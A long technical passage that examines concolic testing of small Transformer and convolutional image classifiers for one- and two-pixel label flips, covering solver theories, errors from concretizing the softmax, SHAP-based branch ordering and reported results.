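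This also explains why most solver calls come back unsatisfiable. The input that has just run satisfies every guard outcome recorded on its path. Each further guard can only shrink the region around that input, and the next guard can be reversed only if its outcome changes somewhere in the remaining region, which most guards' outcomes don't. In the first version of Hong and colleagues' paper, the successful FIFO runs on the two-layer model averaged 6 satisfiable answers and 297 unsatisfiable ones. The method therefore normally spends time on unsatisfiable path constraints, and speeding up these calls matters more than speeding up the satisfiable ones.

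### Several unknowns

With two symbolic coordinates, v and w, the scores can also contain w² and vw. Each guard now divides a plane instead of a line, so its boundary is a curve, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola, rather than a set of points that can be sorted. Two of these curves can cross up to four times, so 2,000 guards can produce nearly 8 million crossings, compared with at most 4,000 boundary points for one unknown.

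The problem remains decidable, meaning some procedure always finishes with the right answer. It belongs to nonlinear real arithmetic, the theory of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. As Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026) explain in *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*, most practical decision procedures for this theory build on cylindrical algebraic decomposition. This method divides the space into cells in which no polynomial changes sign, so testing one point per cell is enough. The number of cells can grow doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns.

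A newer, related method, cylindrical algebraic covering, avoids building all the cells. It fixes a value for v and looks for a suitable w. If there is none, it finds an interval of v values that fail for the same reason, excludes that interval and tries a value outside it. It stops when it finds a solution or when the excluded intervals cover the real line. The original method decided whether a set of polynomial constraints has a solution, and Nalbach and Kremer (2024) extended it to more general formulas in *Extensions of the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering Method for Quantifiers*. *Optimising Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings for use in SMT* (2026) continues the work on its efficiency.

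The revised version uses cvc5, an SMT solver that combines coverings with a cheaper technique called incremental linearization. The second toy path constraint shows how this works. With v between 0 and 3, it reads v² ≥ 1 and v < 1. The solver first replaces v² with a new unknown, z, which it treats as unrelated to v:

z ≥ 1, v < 1, 0 ≤ v ≤ 3.

This is a linear problem, and a fast linear solver might answer v = 0 and z = 1. That answer is wrong because 0² is not 1, so the solver excludes it by adding the constraint z ≤ v. The constraint holds because the curve v² lies on or below the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) when v is between 0 and 1. Now z must be at least 1 and at most v, which is less than 1, so the linear problem has no solution and neither does the original. This proof needed only one line, but other problems need many more, and if adding lines never decides whether a solution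 exists, the solver has to fall back on coverings.

The first version's results suggest that the second unknown adds a lot of computation in practice. Its Transformers classified Fashion-MNIST images, small grey pictures of clothing, so one pixel was one number. On the single-layer model, the SHAP-ranked search flipped the label of 67 out of 100 seeds with one pixel, but only 6 out of 31 with two. Letting a second pixel change cannot make a model more robust, because that pixel can keep its seed value. If the pair includes the pixel from the one-pixel search, every earlier solution still works. The failed two-pixel runs used their full 3,600 seconds on average, so the success rate probably fell because the search took too long.

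### True exponentials

All of this assumes that the guards contain only polynomials. Hong and colleagues ensure this by replacing the softmax's exponentials with concrete numbers. If the exponentials stayed symbolic, the guards of the next attention layer would contain terms such as exp(3v² − 3), and the solver would need a different theory.

According to Gallego-Hernández and colleagues, the only known proof that real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, and all practical procedures are incomplete except for methods that handle very restricted cases. Part of the difficulty is representing solutions exactly. A satisfiable polynomial problem always has a solution in algebraic numbers, such as √2, which a computer can store exactly as a polynomial and an interval containing one of its roots. But the only solution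 of exp(v) = 2 is ln 2, which isn't algebraic. A solver can compute ln 2 to any number of digits, but substituting those digits can't confirm that the equation holds exactly.

Solvers can still make progress on such formulas. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization*, handle exponentials and trigonometric functions by adding straight-line bounds. For instance, exp(x) is never below 1 + x, and between 0 and 1 it never exceeds 1 + 2x. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues instead replace the exponentials, keep the polynomials, and then refine with polynomial facts. They built this into the solver Yices2 and report that it outperformed cvc5, MathSAT and dReal on 2,512 benchmark problems, both satisfiable and unsatisfiable.

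Their solver can also return "δ-satisfiable", which means that the formula has a solution once every condition is loosened by a small tolerance δ. For example, τ < 0 becomes τ < δ. This answer is of little use in a proof, but a concolic tester could treat it almost like an ordinary solution, because it runs the model on every candidate anyway and would detect if the label had not changed. Exponentials are therefore less of an obstacle to testing than to certification, although the formulas would still be far larger than the usual benchmarks.

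### Why the formulas grow so large

Path constraints can be too large even without exponentials. The first version reports path constraints of more than 1 GB in the final layers, large enough to stall the tester. Hong and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since each path constraint includes all the guards before it. Repetition does add to the size, but judging by the arithmetic, it seems to account for the smaller part of it.

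The first version's two-layer model has 784 pixel tokens. Because the attention weights are plain numbers, the first layer's output is still linear in v, so the second layer's guards are also quadratics with three coefficients. At a generous 100 bytes per guard, 1 GB would hold ten million guards. The first layer produces between 1,566 and 613,872 guards per head, or 0.16 to 61 MB, and the second layer adds only 240 guards per head.

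The picture changes if PyCT writes out every multiplication and addition without combining like terms. The number of times v then appears in a second-layer guard follows from the sizes of the layers, assuming that no neuron on the way outputs zero:

- An output of the first attention layer contains v 128 times, once for each entry in the value lists of all heads together.
- The next layer's neurons each add up 784 of these outputs, which makes 100,352.
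- A query or key entry in the second attention layer combines eight neurons, which makes 802,816.
- A guard compares two scores, and each score multiplies at least one query entry by one key entry. That makes at least 3,211,264.

At 30 bytes for each appearance of v, including its weight and the surrounding symbols, one guard takes up about 96 MB, and eleven exceed 1 GB. These sizes are calculated rather than measured from PyCT's files. The paper's worked example shows formulas with their terms combined, though perhaps only for readability. Still, a size above 1 GB is much easier to reach with millions of uncombined terms than with three coefficients per guard.

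If this is right, the remedy is simple. Instead of a growing expression, a concolic value could hold its current number and the three coefficients (a, b, c). Adding two values adds their coefficients. Multiplying bv + c by b′v + c′ gives

(bb′, bc′ + b′c, cc′).

The tester could also keep the permitted v values as a short list of intervals and update it after each guard, without assembling the full path constraint. For a one-coordinate budget, this method would make the SMT solver unnecessary. Combining coefficients in 64-bit arithmetic introduces small rounding errors that the solver's exact arithmetic avoids, but the run on the original model would expose any resulting wrong answer.

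A quadratic in k symbolic coordinates has (k+1)(k+2)/2 coefficients, which is 6 for two coordinates and about 4.7 million if all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image may change. Compact formulas would therefore also help at two coordinates, but the solver would still have to deal with thousands of curves in a plane.

### Timeouts and the answer "unknown"

Hong and colleagues limit the computation for each attack. In the first version, each seed had 3,600 seconds, and one variant of the search abandoned any path constraint that took more than 30 seconds to build, before sending it to the solver. In the revised version, one experiment allows 1,800 seconds per attack and gives the solver 60 seconds per path constraint, so 30 solver timeouts are enough to use up all the time for an attack. That experiment also sets a threshold of 2,000 on path length.

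A threshold on path length can stop a tester from exploring later layers, even when time remains. With 1,024 pixel tokens, the first layer alone contributes at least 2,046 guards, so a tester that discards every path constraint longer than 2,000 never tries to reverse a guard in the second layer.

Time limits can leave most of the worklist untouched. In one of the first version's searches on the two-layer model, the 21 failed runs solved an average of 13 path constraints out of 1,791 recorded, in 3,429 seconds. All of the solved constraints were unsatisfiable. These runs examined less than 1% of their worklists on average, so their failure is very weak evidence about the model.

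The solver's third answer, "unknown", needs similar care. PyCT's test file, *integration_test_pyct.py*, counts it separately from satisfiable and unsatisfiable, under the heading "OTHERWISE". A solver can fail even when a solution is easy to find. According to a comment in the file, CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, could not solve num1 * num2 >= 1000, although 1,000 and 1 are a solution. The variables in that test are integers, and no algorithm can decide all polynomial constraints over the integers. Such constraints are decidable over the reals, but a solver with a 60-second limit can still fail on them.

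The algorithm in the first version of Hong and colleagues' paper has a case for satisfiable and a case for unsatisfiable, but none for unknown. If an implementation responds to unknown by moving on to the next path constraint, it treats unknown as unsatisfiable, and its worklist can run empty while solutions remain. Hong and colleagues claim in that version that, without budgets and with a fair solver, the search eventually attempts every satisfiable path constraint in the region it can reach. Timeouts, length thresholds and unknown answers each violate those conditions. A useful log therefore counts unsatisfiable, unknown, skipped and unattempted path constraints separately. The search has exhausted the paths that its formulas describe only if the last three counts are zero, and even then only for the coordinates chosen at the start.

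## Handling the softmax and the errors this introduces

The formulas become inexact at the first softmax, so a concolic tester can work through its whole worklist and still miss a path. At the softmax, Hong and colleagues pass only plain numbers to `math.exp` and drop the formulas. This is concretization, which *Higher-Order Test Generation* (Godefroid, 2011) defines as replacing a symbolic expression by its current concrete value. From then on, the attention weights are constants, while the values V that they multiply keep their formulas.

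### Why the later formulas stay simple

With one symbolic coordinate v, every entry of V is linear in v. The attention output is a sum of these entries with constant weights, so it is linear too, and it stays linear through the output projection and other affine layers (weighted sums plus an offset). On a given path, a ReLU neuron outputs either its input or zero, which also preserves linearity. The queries and keys in the next attention layer are therefore linear, and their scores have at most degree two. Replacing that layer's softmax weights with constants makes its attention output linear again. No guard therefore contains a power higher than v², however many layers of these kinds the model has.

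If the exponentials stayed symbolic, the toy model's attention output would be a fraction with exp((3 − 3v²)/√2) in both its numerator and its denominator. The scores in a second attention layer would contain products of two such fractions. Layer normalization, a standard step in large Transformers, would also break the pattern because it divides by the spread of a token's entries. The models in the first version of the paper don't use layer normalization.

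The point at which the program replaces a formula with a concrete number affects whether its guards are exact. In *Deconstructing Dynamic Symbolic Execution*, Ball and Daniel suggest concretizing nonlinear arithmetic, such as x·x·x, when the solver can't be expected to handle it. In attention, this would affect every product of a query and a key that both depend on v. With the common factor 1/√2 left out, the toy model's score S[0,0] would become 27, and the guard in row 0 would become 6(v+1) > 27. The solver might return v = 4, but the real comparison there is 30 > 75, so the guard is still false. Hong and colleagues concretize one step later, so all guards in the first attention layer are exact.

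Only guards that use the output of a softmax can be wrong. In the first version's single-layer model, a weighted sum turns the attention output directly into ten class scores, so the inexact formulas never reach the solver unless that step has guards of its own. They do reach it in the two-layer model, because the second attention layer compares scores that it computes from the first layer's output.

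### The toy model after the softmax

In the two-token model, all output weights and the output offset are 1. The output for a token is therefore the sum of its two attention entries, plus 1. The value entries of the first token add up to 3v + 3 and those of the second to 6, so

Y[t] = P[t,0] · (3v + 3) + P[t,1] · 6 + 1.

At the seed value v = 2, the weights are about (0.998, 0.002) for the first token and (0.986, 0.014) for the second. With these numbers in place of the exponentials, the formulas for the two outputs are

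Y₀ ≈ 2.995v + 4.005,

Y₁ ≈ 2.958v + 4.042.

The first version of the paper gives 2.994v + 4.006 for Y₀ because it rounds the weights before multiplying. It also misprints one exponential as exp(−12/√2), which should be exp(−6/√2) based on the scores. Its printed weights, 0.986 and 0.014, match the correct exponent, whereas the misprinted one would give about 0.9998 and 0.0002.

The real outputs are easy to compute for comparison. The two weights in a row add up to one, so the formula for Y simplifies to

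Y[t] = 7 + 3(v − 1) · P[t,0].

When a row has two scores, the first softmax weight is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. For the first token, d is 3(v² − 1)/√2, and for the second it is 6(v − 1)/√2. The table compares the formulas from the run at v = 2 with the real outputs.

| v | Y₀, formula | Y₀, real | Y₁, formula | Y₁, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4.98 | −5.00 | −4.83 | 7.00 |
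| −2 | −1.98 | −1.98 | −1.87 | 7.00 |
| −1 | 1.01 | 4.00 | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| 0 | 4.01 | 6.68 | 4.04 | 6.96 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 9.96 | 9.96 |

The formula for Y₁ is off by almost 12 at v = −3. At v = 2 the second token attends almost entirely to the first, and in the formula this never changes. In reality, the second token shifts to attending to itself as v falls below 1, and its output settles at 7. The formula for Y₀ is accurate at both ends of the table because the first token attends mostly to itself whenever v² is large.

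Even close to the current input, the formula can be wrong about whether the output rises or falls. A run at v = 0 gives Y₁ ≈ 0.042v + 6.958, which rises with v, but the real output falls from 6.958 at v = 0 to 6.942 at v = 0.1. Raising v increases the first token's value, which the formula includes. It also increases the second token's attention to the first token, which the formula leaves out. This shift in attention lowers the output because the first token's value is still the lower of the two.

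### Two kinds of wrong answer

Suppose a ReLU neuron after the attention block has pre-activation Y₁. At v = 2 the neuron is active, so the tester queries the solver for an input with Y₁ ≤ 0. Let v range from −3 to 2, and ignore the row-maximum guards. Any v up to about −1.37 satisfies the formula, so the solver might return v = −2. On that input the real Y₁ is 7, so the neuron stays active and the run diverges from the predicted path. No other v would have worked, since the real Y₁ never falls below about 6.8.

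A neuron whose sum is Y₁ − Y₀ − 1 is inactive at v = 2, so the tester looks for a v where Y₁ > Y₀ + 1. The formulas give Y₁ − Y₀ as about 0.037(1 − v), which is at most 0.15 in this range, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". In the real model, however, Y₁ − Y₀ is 12 at v = −3, and the condition holds for every v from −3 to about −0.61.

The first error wastes one run of the model, and the tester can detect it by comparing the actual path with the requested one. The second error goes undetected because the tester discards the path constraint and logs it as settled, as it would any other unsatisfiable one.

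The row-maximum guards prevent both errors in this case. The full path constraint from the run at v = 2 includes these guards, which keep v between 1 and 2. Neither condition holds anywhere in that interval, so "unsatisfiable" is the right answer to both. To reach v = −3, the tester first has to reverse the guard in row 1. The new run computes new weights and gives Y₀ ≈ 3v + 4 and Y₁ ≈ 7, which are almost exact around v = −3.

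Smaller errors remain even on the seed's own path. For v between 1 and 2, the formulas put Y₀ at most 0.037 above Y₁, so the solver rejects the condition Y₀ > Y₁ + 0.05. But at v = 1.5 the real outputs are 8.40 and 8.34, so the condition holds. The solver can also return an input that fails the tester's condition. If the condition is Y₀ ≤ Y₁ + 0.03, the formulas allow every v up to 1.80, so the solver may return v = 1.5, where the condition actually fails.

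With more tokens, attention can shift much further without changing the outcome of any row-maximum guard. Suppose one score in a row of 1,024 is 10 higher than the others, which are all equal. Its weight is about 96%. If its lead shrinks to 1, its weight drops to about 0.3%, but it is still the maximum and every guard in the row has the same outcome. A formula that still uses 96% would give an almost entirely wrong output for that token.

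### What a row-maximum guard marks

The row maximum is there only to prevent overflow. Subtracting any constant c from every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, because

exp(S[t,u] − c) = exp(S[t,u]) · exp(−c),

and the factor exp(−c) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax, where it cancels. Both branches of the guard `scores[t][u] > current` therefore lead to the same mathematical function. A programmer could even find the maximum using plain numbers. The model would compute the same outputs, but PyCT would record no guards in attention and have nothing to solve there.

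Reversing a ReLU neuron's guard, unlike reversing a row-maximum guard, changes every formula that uses the neuron. In a ReLU network, the guard outcomes determine the exact formulas for the class scores, so DeepCheck could put the label change directly into its constraints. In attention, the outcomes of the row-maximum guards don't determine the weights. The runs at v = 2 and v = 1.5 follow the same path through the toy model, but the first gives Y₁ ≈ 2.958v + 4.042 and the second Y₁ ≈ 2.679v + 4.321.

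With two tokens, a row-maximum guard changes its outcome where both tokens receive equal weight. The scores are continuous at that point, so the label need not change there. Suppose the toy model has two classes, one with the score Y₁ and the other with a fixed score of 8.5. At v = 2, Y₁ is 9.96 and the first class wins. The label changes at v ≈ 1.55, but the guards change their outcomes only at v = 1 and v = −1. Reversing the guard in row 0 might give v = 0.5, where Y₁ is 6.84 and the second class wins. This changes the label only because the solution happened to lie beyond the class boundary, and the change to the input is about three times as large as necessary.

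In longer rows, many guards don't involve the token with the largest weight. The loop compares each score with the highest one so far, so in a row with the scores 1, 2 and 10, the first guard compares 2 with 1. Those two tokens receive about 0.03% and 0.01% of the attention. Reversing that guard changes which of the two scores is higher but hardly affects the output. The solver treats these guards like any others, so the order in which the tester works through them matters a great deal.

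Reversing a row-maximum guard can still be useful because it gives the tester a new input on which two scores have swapped order, and the model may respond to it differently. Running the model on this input also produces new attention weights for the later formulas. A tester could get both the input and the weights without a solver by trying other values of v, so the guards are useful for choosing which values to try.

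### Is it an under-approximation?

The first version describes its symbolic treatment of attention as "under-approximate", meaning that the solver explores only some feasible branches and may miss label flips. The term has a stricter meaning in testing theory. Godefroid calls a path constraint sound if every input that satisfies it follows the intended path, and complete if every input that follows the path satisfies it. An under-approximation must be sound, but it need not be complete because it may leave out inputs.

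The toy model's formulas are neither under-approximations nor over-approximations. The input v = 1.5 satisfies the path constraint for Y₀ ≤ Y₁ + 0.03 without following that path, which rules out an under-approximation. It also follows the path for Y₀ > Y₁ + 0.05 without satisfying the constraint, which rules out an over-approximation. The revised version accurately uses the term "approximation". The older term, "under-approximation", does fit the tool's final output, because the tester runs the original model on every candidate and so reports only real label flips, which are a subset of those that exist.

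Godefroid illustrates the problem with a hash function that the solver can't analyse:

```
if x == hash(y):
    if y == 10: error()
```

Suppose the program runs on x = 567 and y = 42, and hash(42) = 567. The tester replaces hash(y) with 567 and records the constraints x = 567 and y ≠ 10. Negating the second constraint gives x = 567 and y = 10, but unless hash(10) is also 567, the new run fails the first test and never reaches the second. The Transformer has the same problem, with exp in place of the hash function.

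Sound concretization avoids this divergence by fixing every input that appears in a concretized expression at its current value. Here it adds y = 42 to the path constraint, so the solver correctly finds no solution for y = 10. In a similar example from Ball and Daniel, an unknown function returns 42 for x = 5013, so the condition y = 42 is sound only together with x = 5013. They also find unsound path constraints necessary and useful in practice.

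For the toy model, sound concretization would add v = 2 to every path constraint after the softmax, leaving no new input to find. Fixing only the exponents, rather than the input itself, would help little. In row 0, (3 − 3v²)/√2 has its current value of −9/√2 when v is 2 or −2, but in row 1, (6 − 6v)/√2 has its current value only when v is 2, so together they still force v = 2. Any exponent that depends on v is a polynomial of degree at most two, so it takes its current value at no more than one other point. With thousands of exponents, a new input would exist only if that point were the same for all of them.

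The guards before the exponentials would remain free. Godefroid also describes a variant that adds the restriction only when a guard uses the concretized number. With several attention heads, this variant would leave all row-maximum guards in the first layer free, even if the program finishes one head's softmax before starting the next head. It would still lose every later guard that depends on v through a softmax, so a sound tester of this kind could explore only the first attention layer.

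Godefroid doesn't recommend sound concretization in all cases. If the first line of his example is `x != hash(y)` and the program runs on x = 33 and y = 42, the sound path constraint again fixes y at 42 and misses the error. Solving the unsound constraint gives y = 10 and some x other than 567, which very probably reaches the error because hash(10) is unlikely to equal x. He calls this a "good divergence". He also objects that a sound tool has to detect every place where its symbolic reasoning is imprecise. That is hard for a large program but easier here, because values are deliberately concretized in only one function of the rewritten model.

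For a search for label flips, the unsound version is a sensible choice. Any permitted input with a new label counts as a success, whichever path it takes, and a wrong candidate wastes only one solver call and one run. However, after the first softmax, an "unsatisfiable" result no longer proves that no input takes the requested path. DART, the 2005 tool that Godefroid helped to build, sets a flag once it has concretized something. It then no longer treats its search as complete, and keeps running when it runs out of paths. The algorithm in the first version of Hong and colleagues' paper has no such flag and stops when the worklist is empty. It also doesn't compare the path of a new run with the requested one, so its logs can't be used to count how often the approximation led to a wrong path.

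### The exponential function in the 2024 tool

Yu and colleagues also had to deal with `math.exp`, which their tanh and sigmoid functions use. Their hand-written exponential function contains the inequality

1 + s < exp(s) < 1 + 2s,

which holds for every s between 0 and 1. The lower bound follows from the series exp(s) = 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + …, whose terms are all positive. For the upper bound, the terms after s add up to less than 0.72s. These look like bounds that a solver could use in place of the exponential, but the tool doesn't use them that way. It checks the inequality as one more guard and then returns a plain number, so later layers receive a constant, just as in the Transformer.

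The guard also behaves oddly. In their recurrent example, s is 1.028 + 0.1x, with a current value of 0.948, and exp(0.948) is 2.5805. The tool records the guard with this number in it:

1 + s ≤ 2.5805 ≤ 1 + 2s.

This is true for s between 0.79 and 1.58. Earlier guards limit s to the range from 0 to 1, so the opposite outcome requires s < 0.79. The solver might return x = −5, which makes s equal to 0.528. But the new run computes exp(0.528), about 1.70, and compares it with 1.528 and 2.056, so the guard is true again. The inequality holds for every s between 0 and 1, so every solution in that range leads to a divergence.

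Yu and colleagues added the guard to obtain inputs outside the current range, and it works for that purpose. It moves the argument of the exponential to a new value, and the new run may have a different label. The guard would not work for attention without changes, because the softmax first subtracts the row maximum, so its exponents are never positive.

### Keeping the exponential in the formula

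A solver can also reason about the exponential itself. Godefroid's own proposal, higher-order test generation, represents a function such as hash by a symbol h, constrained only by the values seen in earlier runs. The solver then looks for a way to choose inputs that works whatever h is. In the first hash example, it sets y to 10 and x to h(10). If h(10) is not yet known, the tester runs the program once with y = 10 to get its value, say 66, and then runs it again with x = 66 and y = 10. This works because x can change without affecting the hash. In the Transformer with a one-coordinate budget, v affects both the exponentials and the values, so there is no second input to adjust. The method also doesn't use known properties of exp, such as that it is always positive and increasing.

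Incremental linearization, which Cimatti and colleagues extended to exponentials, does use such facts. On the toy model it would correct the first wrong answer, Y₁ ≤ 0, with a single line. Let e stand for exp(6(1 − v)/√2), the ratio of the second token's two weights. Then

Y₁ = 1 + (3v + 3 + 6e)/(1 + e),

and multiplying by 1 + e, which is positive, turns Y₁ ≤ 0 into

3v + 4 + 7e ≤ 0.

The solver first treats e as an arbitrary positive number and may propose v = −2 and e = 0.1. The real e at v = −2 is about 337,000. To exclude the wrong answer, the solver adds a line that the exponential never falls below:

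e ≥ 1 + 6(1 − v)/√2.

Because e is positive, v has to be below −4/3. With the new line, e is then at least 10.9, so 7e is at least 76. But 7e can be no larger than −3v − 4, which is at most 5 in the permitted range. The condition therefore has no solution, and the tester avoids a divergence.

The size of the formula makes it difficult to solve. For 1,024 tokens and one symbolic coordinate in the first layer, at least 2,046 exponentials per head depend on v, and each adds an unknown. Multiplying out the fractions works for one output, but a second attention layer multiplies these outputs with each other, so the solver also has to bound products of exponentials. Tools that try to prove robustness enclose the softmax between simpler functions, which makes the bounds somewhat loose. A tester doesn't need bounds that hold everywhere, so it can first try a method that takes less computation.

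### Correcting the weights after a divergence

When a solution turns out to be wrong, the run that revealed the error has already computed the correct attention weights at that point. The tester can put these weights into the formulas and run the solver again on the same condition. In the earlier example, the condition was Y₀ ≤ Y₁ + 0.03 for v between 1 and 2, and the solver returned v = 1.5. With the weights from v = 1.5, Y₀ − Y₁ becomes about 0.123(v − 1), so the condition requires v ≤ 1.24. If the solver then returns v = 1.2, the real difference is 0.01, and the second attempt succeeds.

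The formulas remain as simple as before, and each correction needs one more run and one more solver call. The attempts may not converge, since the weights at the new point may be wrong for the next one. Restricting v to a small interval around the last run would keep the errors smaller but take more steps. Hong and colleagues' tester already does part of this correction, because it records fresh path constraints from every new input. It doesn't retry the path it failed to reach, though the new run may lead there by another route.

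This kind of correction needs a wrong solution to start from. When the solver wrongly answers "unsatisfiable", the tester has no input to run and so gets no new weights. The tester could keep the rejected conditions from later layers and retry each one whenever another run follows the same path up to that guard. For example, the solver rejected Y₀ > Y₁ + 0.05 with the weights from v = 2. With the weights from v = 1.5, the condition becomes 0.123(v − 1) > 0.05, which allows v = 1.7, where the real value of Y₀ − Y₁ is 0.065.

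## Choosing which branch to solve next

The solver takes one path constraint at a time, but a single run of the model can record thousands. For an image with 1,024 pixel tokens, each head in the first attention layer adds at least 2,046. Even at one second per solver call, 1,800 seconds would not be enough to try every path constraint from the seed alone, and most of them would be unsatisfiable. The order in which the tester solves path constraints therefore strongly affects whether it finds a label flip in time.

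Testers of ordinary software call this problem path explosion. The survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) describes constraint solving as the largest bottleneck on big programs. It describes heuristics that try promising paths first as a common response.

Choosing the next branch is a separate step in the concolic loop. In the general algorithm in *Enhancing Dynamic Symbolic Execution by Automatically Learning Search Heuristics* (2019), a function called Choose picks a recorded path and then a branch on it to negate. Replacing this function changes the order of the solver calls but not the formulas. Many search heuristics aim at coverage. *Empc* (2025) gives the example of md2u, which steers the search towards the closest branch that no test has reached, and adds that fixed heuristics do not generalize to all kinds of programs. Coverage is the wrong target when the goal is to change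 the classifier's predicted label, so Hong and colleagues rank branches by their estimated effect on the class scores.

### What FIFO order does

The simplest options are a queue and a stack, and Yu and colleagues' 2024 tool can use either. It records path constraints in the order the program reaches the guards. A queue returns the oldest entry first (FIFO), so the tester starts by reversing the earliest guards. A stack returns the newest entry first, so the tester starts with the deepest guard. In the toy Transformer, the queue begins with row 0 and v² < 1, while the stack begins with row 1 and v ≤ −1.

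Within a single run, FIFO order matches shortest path first, because each guard's path constraint is one guard longer than the one before. The two orders differ once there is a second run. Suppose the seed's run records path constraints of lengths 0 to 1,999, and the first satisfiable one has length 40. The new input's run follows the seed's through the first 40 guards, takes the opposite branch at the next, and then adds its own path constraints from length 41 upwards. A tester using FIFO order finishes the seed's remaining 1,959 path constraints before starting the new ones. A tester that always takes the shortest path constraint moves back and forth between the two runs.

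### SHAP influence

SHAP explains a model's output on one input. It takes the difference between that output and the average output on a set of background inputs, and divides this difference among the values that make up the input. Yu and colleagues use it to choose pixels. Hong and colleagues also apply it to neurons, by treating everything after a layer as a smaller model whose input is that layer's values. The revised version uses 30 background images.

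Take a layer with d neurons and one class score o. For any set U of these neurons, let v(U) be the class score when the neurons in U keep their values from the seed and the others take their values from a background image, averaged over all background images. The contribution of neuron j to class score o is

Φ(j,o) = Σ_U [ |U|! · (d − |U| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(U ∪ {j}) − v(U) ],

where the sum covers every set U that does not contain j. The formula has a simple interpretation. Start with all neurons at their background values and switch them to their seed values one by one, in random order. Φ(j,o) is the average change in the class score at the moment when j switches.

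The influence of a neuron is the average size of its contributions, ignoring their signs, over all classes:

influence(j) = average over o of |Φ(j,o)|.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, p and q, and the network computes two class scores from them, p·q and −3p. On the seed, p = 3 and q = 2. On the only background image, p = 1 and q = 0. The first class score is 0 with both background values, 0 if only p switches to its seed value, 2 if only q switches, and 6 if both do. Switching p adds 0 if p goes first and 4 if it goes second, so its average contribution is 2. Switching q adds 2 or 6, so its average contribution is 4. These contributions sum to the full difference of 6. The second class score depends only on p, which contributes −6. Averaging the absolute contributions over the two classes gives p an influence of (2 + 6)/2 = 4 and q an influence of (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

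Calculating the contributions exactly requires evaluating every subset of the layer's neurons, and a layer of 128 neurons has about 3 × 10³⁸ subsets. Hong and colleagues therefore estimate the contributions with SHAP software, once per seed, before the search starts. After several solver calls, the neurons may behave quite differently on the new inputs than they did on the seed, but the ranking still uses the seed's estimates.

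A neuron can have high influence without affecting the label. If a neuron adds 5 to every class score, its influence is 5, but the same class has the highest score with or without it. The label depends on the gap between the two highest scores, so a neuron's contribution to this gap would be a more direct measure. Hong and colleagues average over all classes to avoid tying the ranking to a single target class.

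Low influence can also be misleading. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on the seed and on all 30 background images has zero influence, because replacing zero with zero changes nothing. But activating the neuron, which a concolic tester would do by reversing a guard, might still flip the label.

### From a guard to its neurons

SHAP scores neurons rather than guards, so Hong and colleagues link each guard in the worklist to the neurons that its computation affects. They use these links only for ranking, and define a guard's influence as the average influence of its linked neurons, or zero if it has none. When the program is computing a single output neuron, the guard is linked to that neuron. When it is computing an intermediate value, the guard is linked to all output neurons that depend on that value. If the tool cannot determine which neurons a guard affects, it links the guard to the whole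 output layer.

In attention, the row-maximum loop for token t affects that token's attention weights, and through them row t of the layer's output. The first version's code registers this row before the loop begins, so every comparison in the loop has the same influence score. In the earlier row with scores 1, 2 and 10, for example, SHAP ranks the comparison of 2 with 1 as high as that of 10 with 2, although only the second has much effect on the output.

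This makes the ranking coarse. With 1,024 tokens, the row of the symbolic coordinate has 1,023 guards per head, all with the same influence. The tester can use SHAP to choose a row, but needs another criterion to order the guards within it.

### Networks with skip connections

The definition of influence assumes that the rest of the network depends only on the layer being measured. Networks such as ResNet18, an image classifier also tested in the revised version, break this assumption with skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. If a block computes x + g(x), the layers after it depend on both x and the neuron values inside g. A smaller model therefore can't start from the neurons inside g alone, so SHAP can't treat them as its only inputs.

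For these networks, Hong and colleagues replace the SHAP values with a gradient-based score. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when a neuron's value changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can follow every route from the neuron to the output while the skipped values stay unchanged. It also computes the gradients for all neurons in one backward pass per output.

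Gradients and SHAP values can rank neurons differently. If a neuron has the same value on the seed as on every background image, its SHAP value is 0, but its gradient can still be large. If a neuron feeds only into a ReLU whose input is well below zero, a tiny change to the neuron has no effect, so its gradient is 0. Its SHAP value may still be nonzero if a typical background value would activate the ReLU.

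### Combining influence with path length

A guard with high influence may come so late in the run that its path constraint is too large to solve in time. The revised version therefore combines influence with path length, L, in a single priority:

priority = (1 − α) · log₁₀(influence + 10⁻¹²) − α · log₁₀(L + 1).

The tester first solves the path constraint with the highest priority. The constant 10⁻¹² avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Priority depends only on influence at α = 0 and only on path length at α = 1.

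For example, a guard with influence 10⁻² at path length 999 has priority −2(1 − α) − 3α = −2 − α, while a guard with influence 10⁻⁴ at path length 99 has priority −4(1 − α) − 2α = −4 + 2α.

| α | Influence 10⁻², length 999 | Influence 10⁻⁴, length 99 | Solved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −4 | longer path |
| 0.6 | −2.6 | −2.8 | longer path |
| 2/3 | −2.67 | −2.67 | tie |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | shorter path |

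The longer path comes first for every α below 2/3, and the shorter one for every α above it.

If L + 1 is ten times larger, the influence has to be 10^(α/(1−α)) times larger to compensate. That factor is 10 at α = 0.5, about 32 at α = 0.6 and 10,000 at α = 0.8. Path length already has a strong effect at α = 0.6, where a guard at length 1,600 needs about 176 times the influence of a guard at length 50 to come first.

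The constant inside the logarithm also affects the order. At α = 0.6, a guard with zero influence has a priority of −4.8 even if its path length is 0. A guard with influence 10⁻⁴ and path length 1,999 has a priority of about −3.6, so it comes first. Guards that belong to neurons with an estimated influence of zero therefore end up near the back of the worklist, however easy they are to solve.

### Tests in the first version

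The first version of Hong and colleagues' paper compares influence-based orders with FIFO on three small models. These are a 678-parameter convolutional network for MNIST digits and two Transformers for Fashion-MNIST, one with a single attention layer and one with two. The last two columns are averages over successful attacks only.

| Model and pixel budget | Order | Flips | Path constraints solved | Seconds |
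|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, up to 8 | influence | 39 of 99 | 1,158 | 612 |
| | FIFO | 15 of 99 | 1,304 | 608 |
| One layer, 1 | influence | 67 of 100 | 164 | 1,031 |
| | FIFO | 65 of 100 | 321 | 1,272 |
| One layer, 2 | influence | 6 of 31 | 90 | 1,532 |
| | FIFO | 1 of 33 | 1 | 536 |
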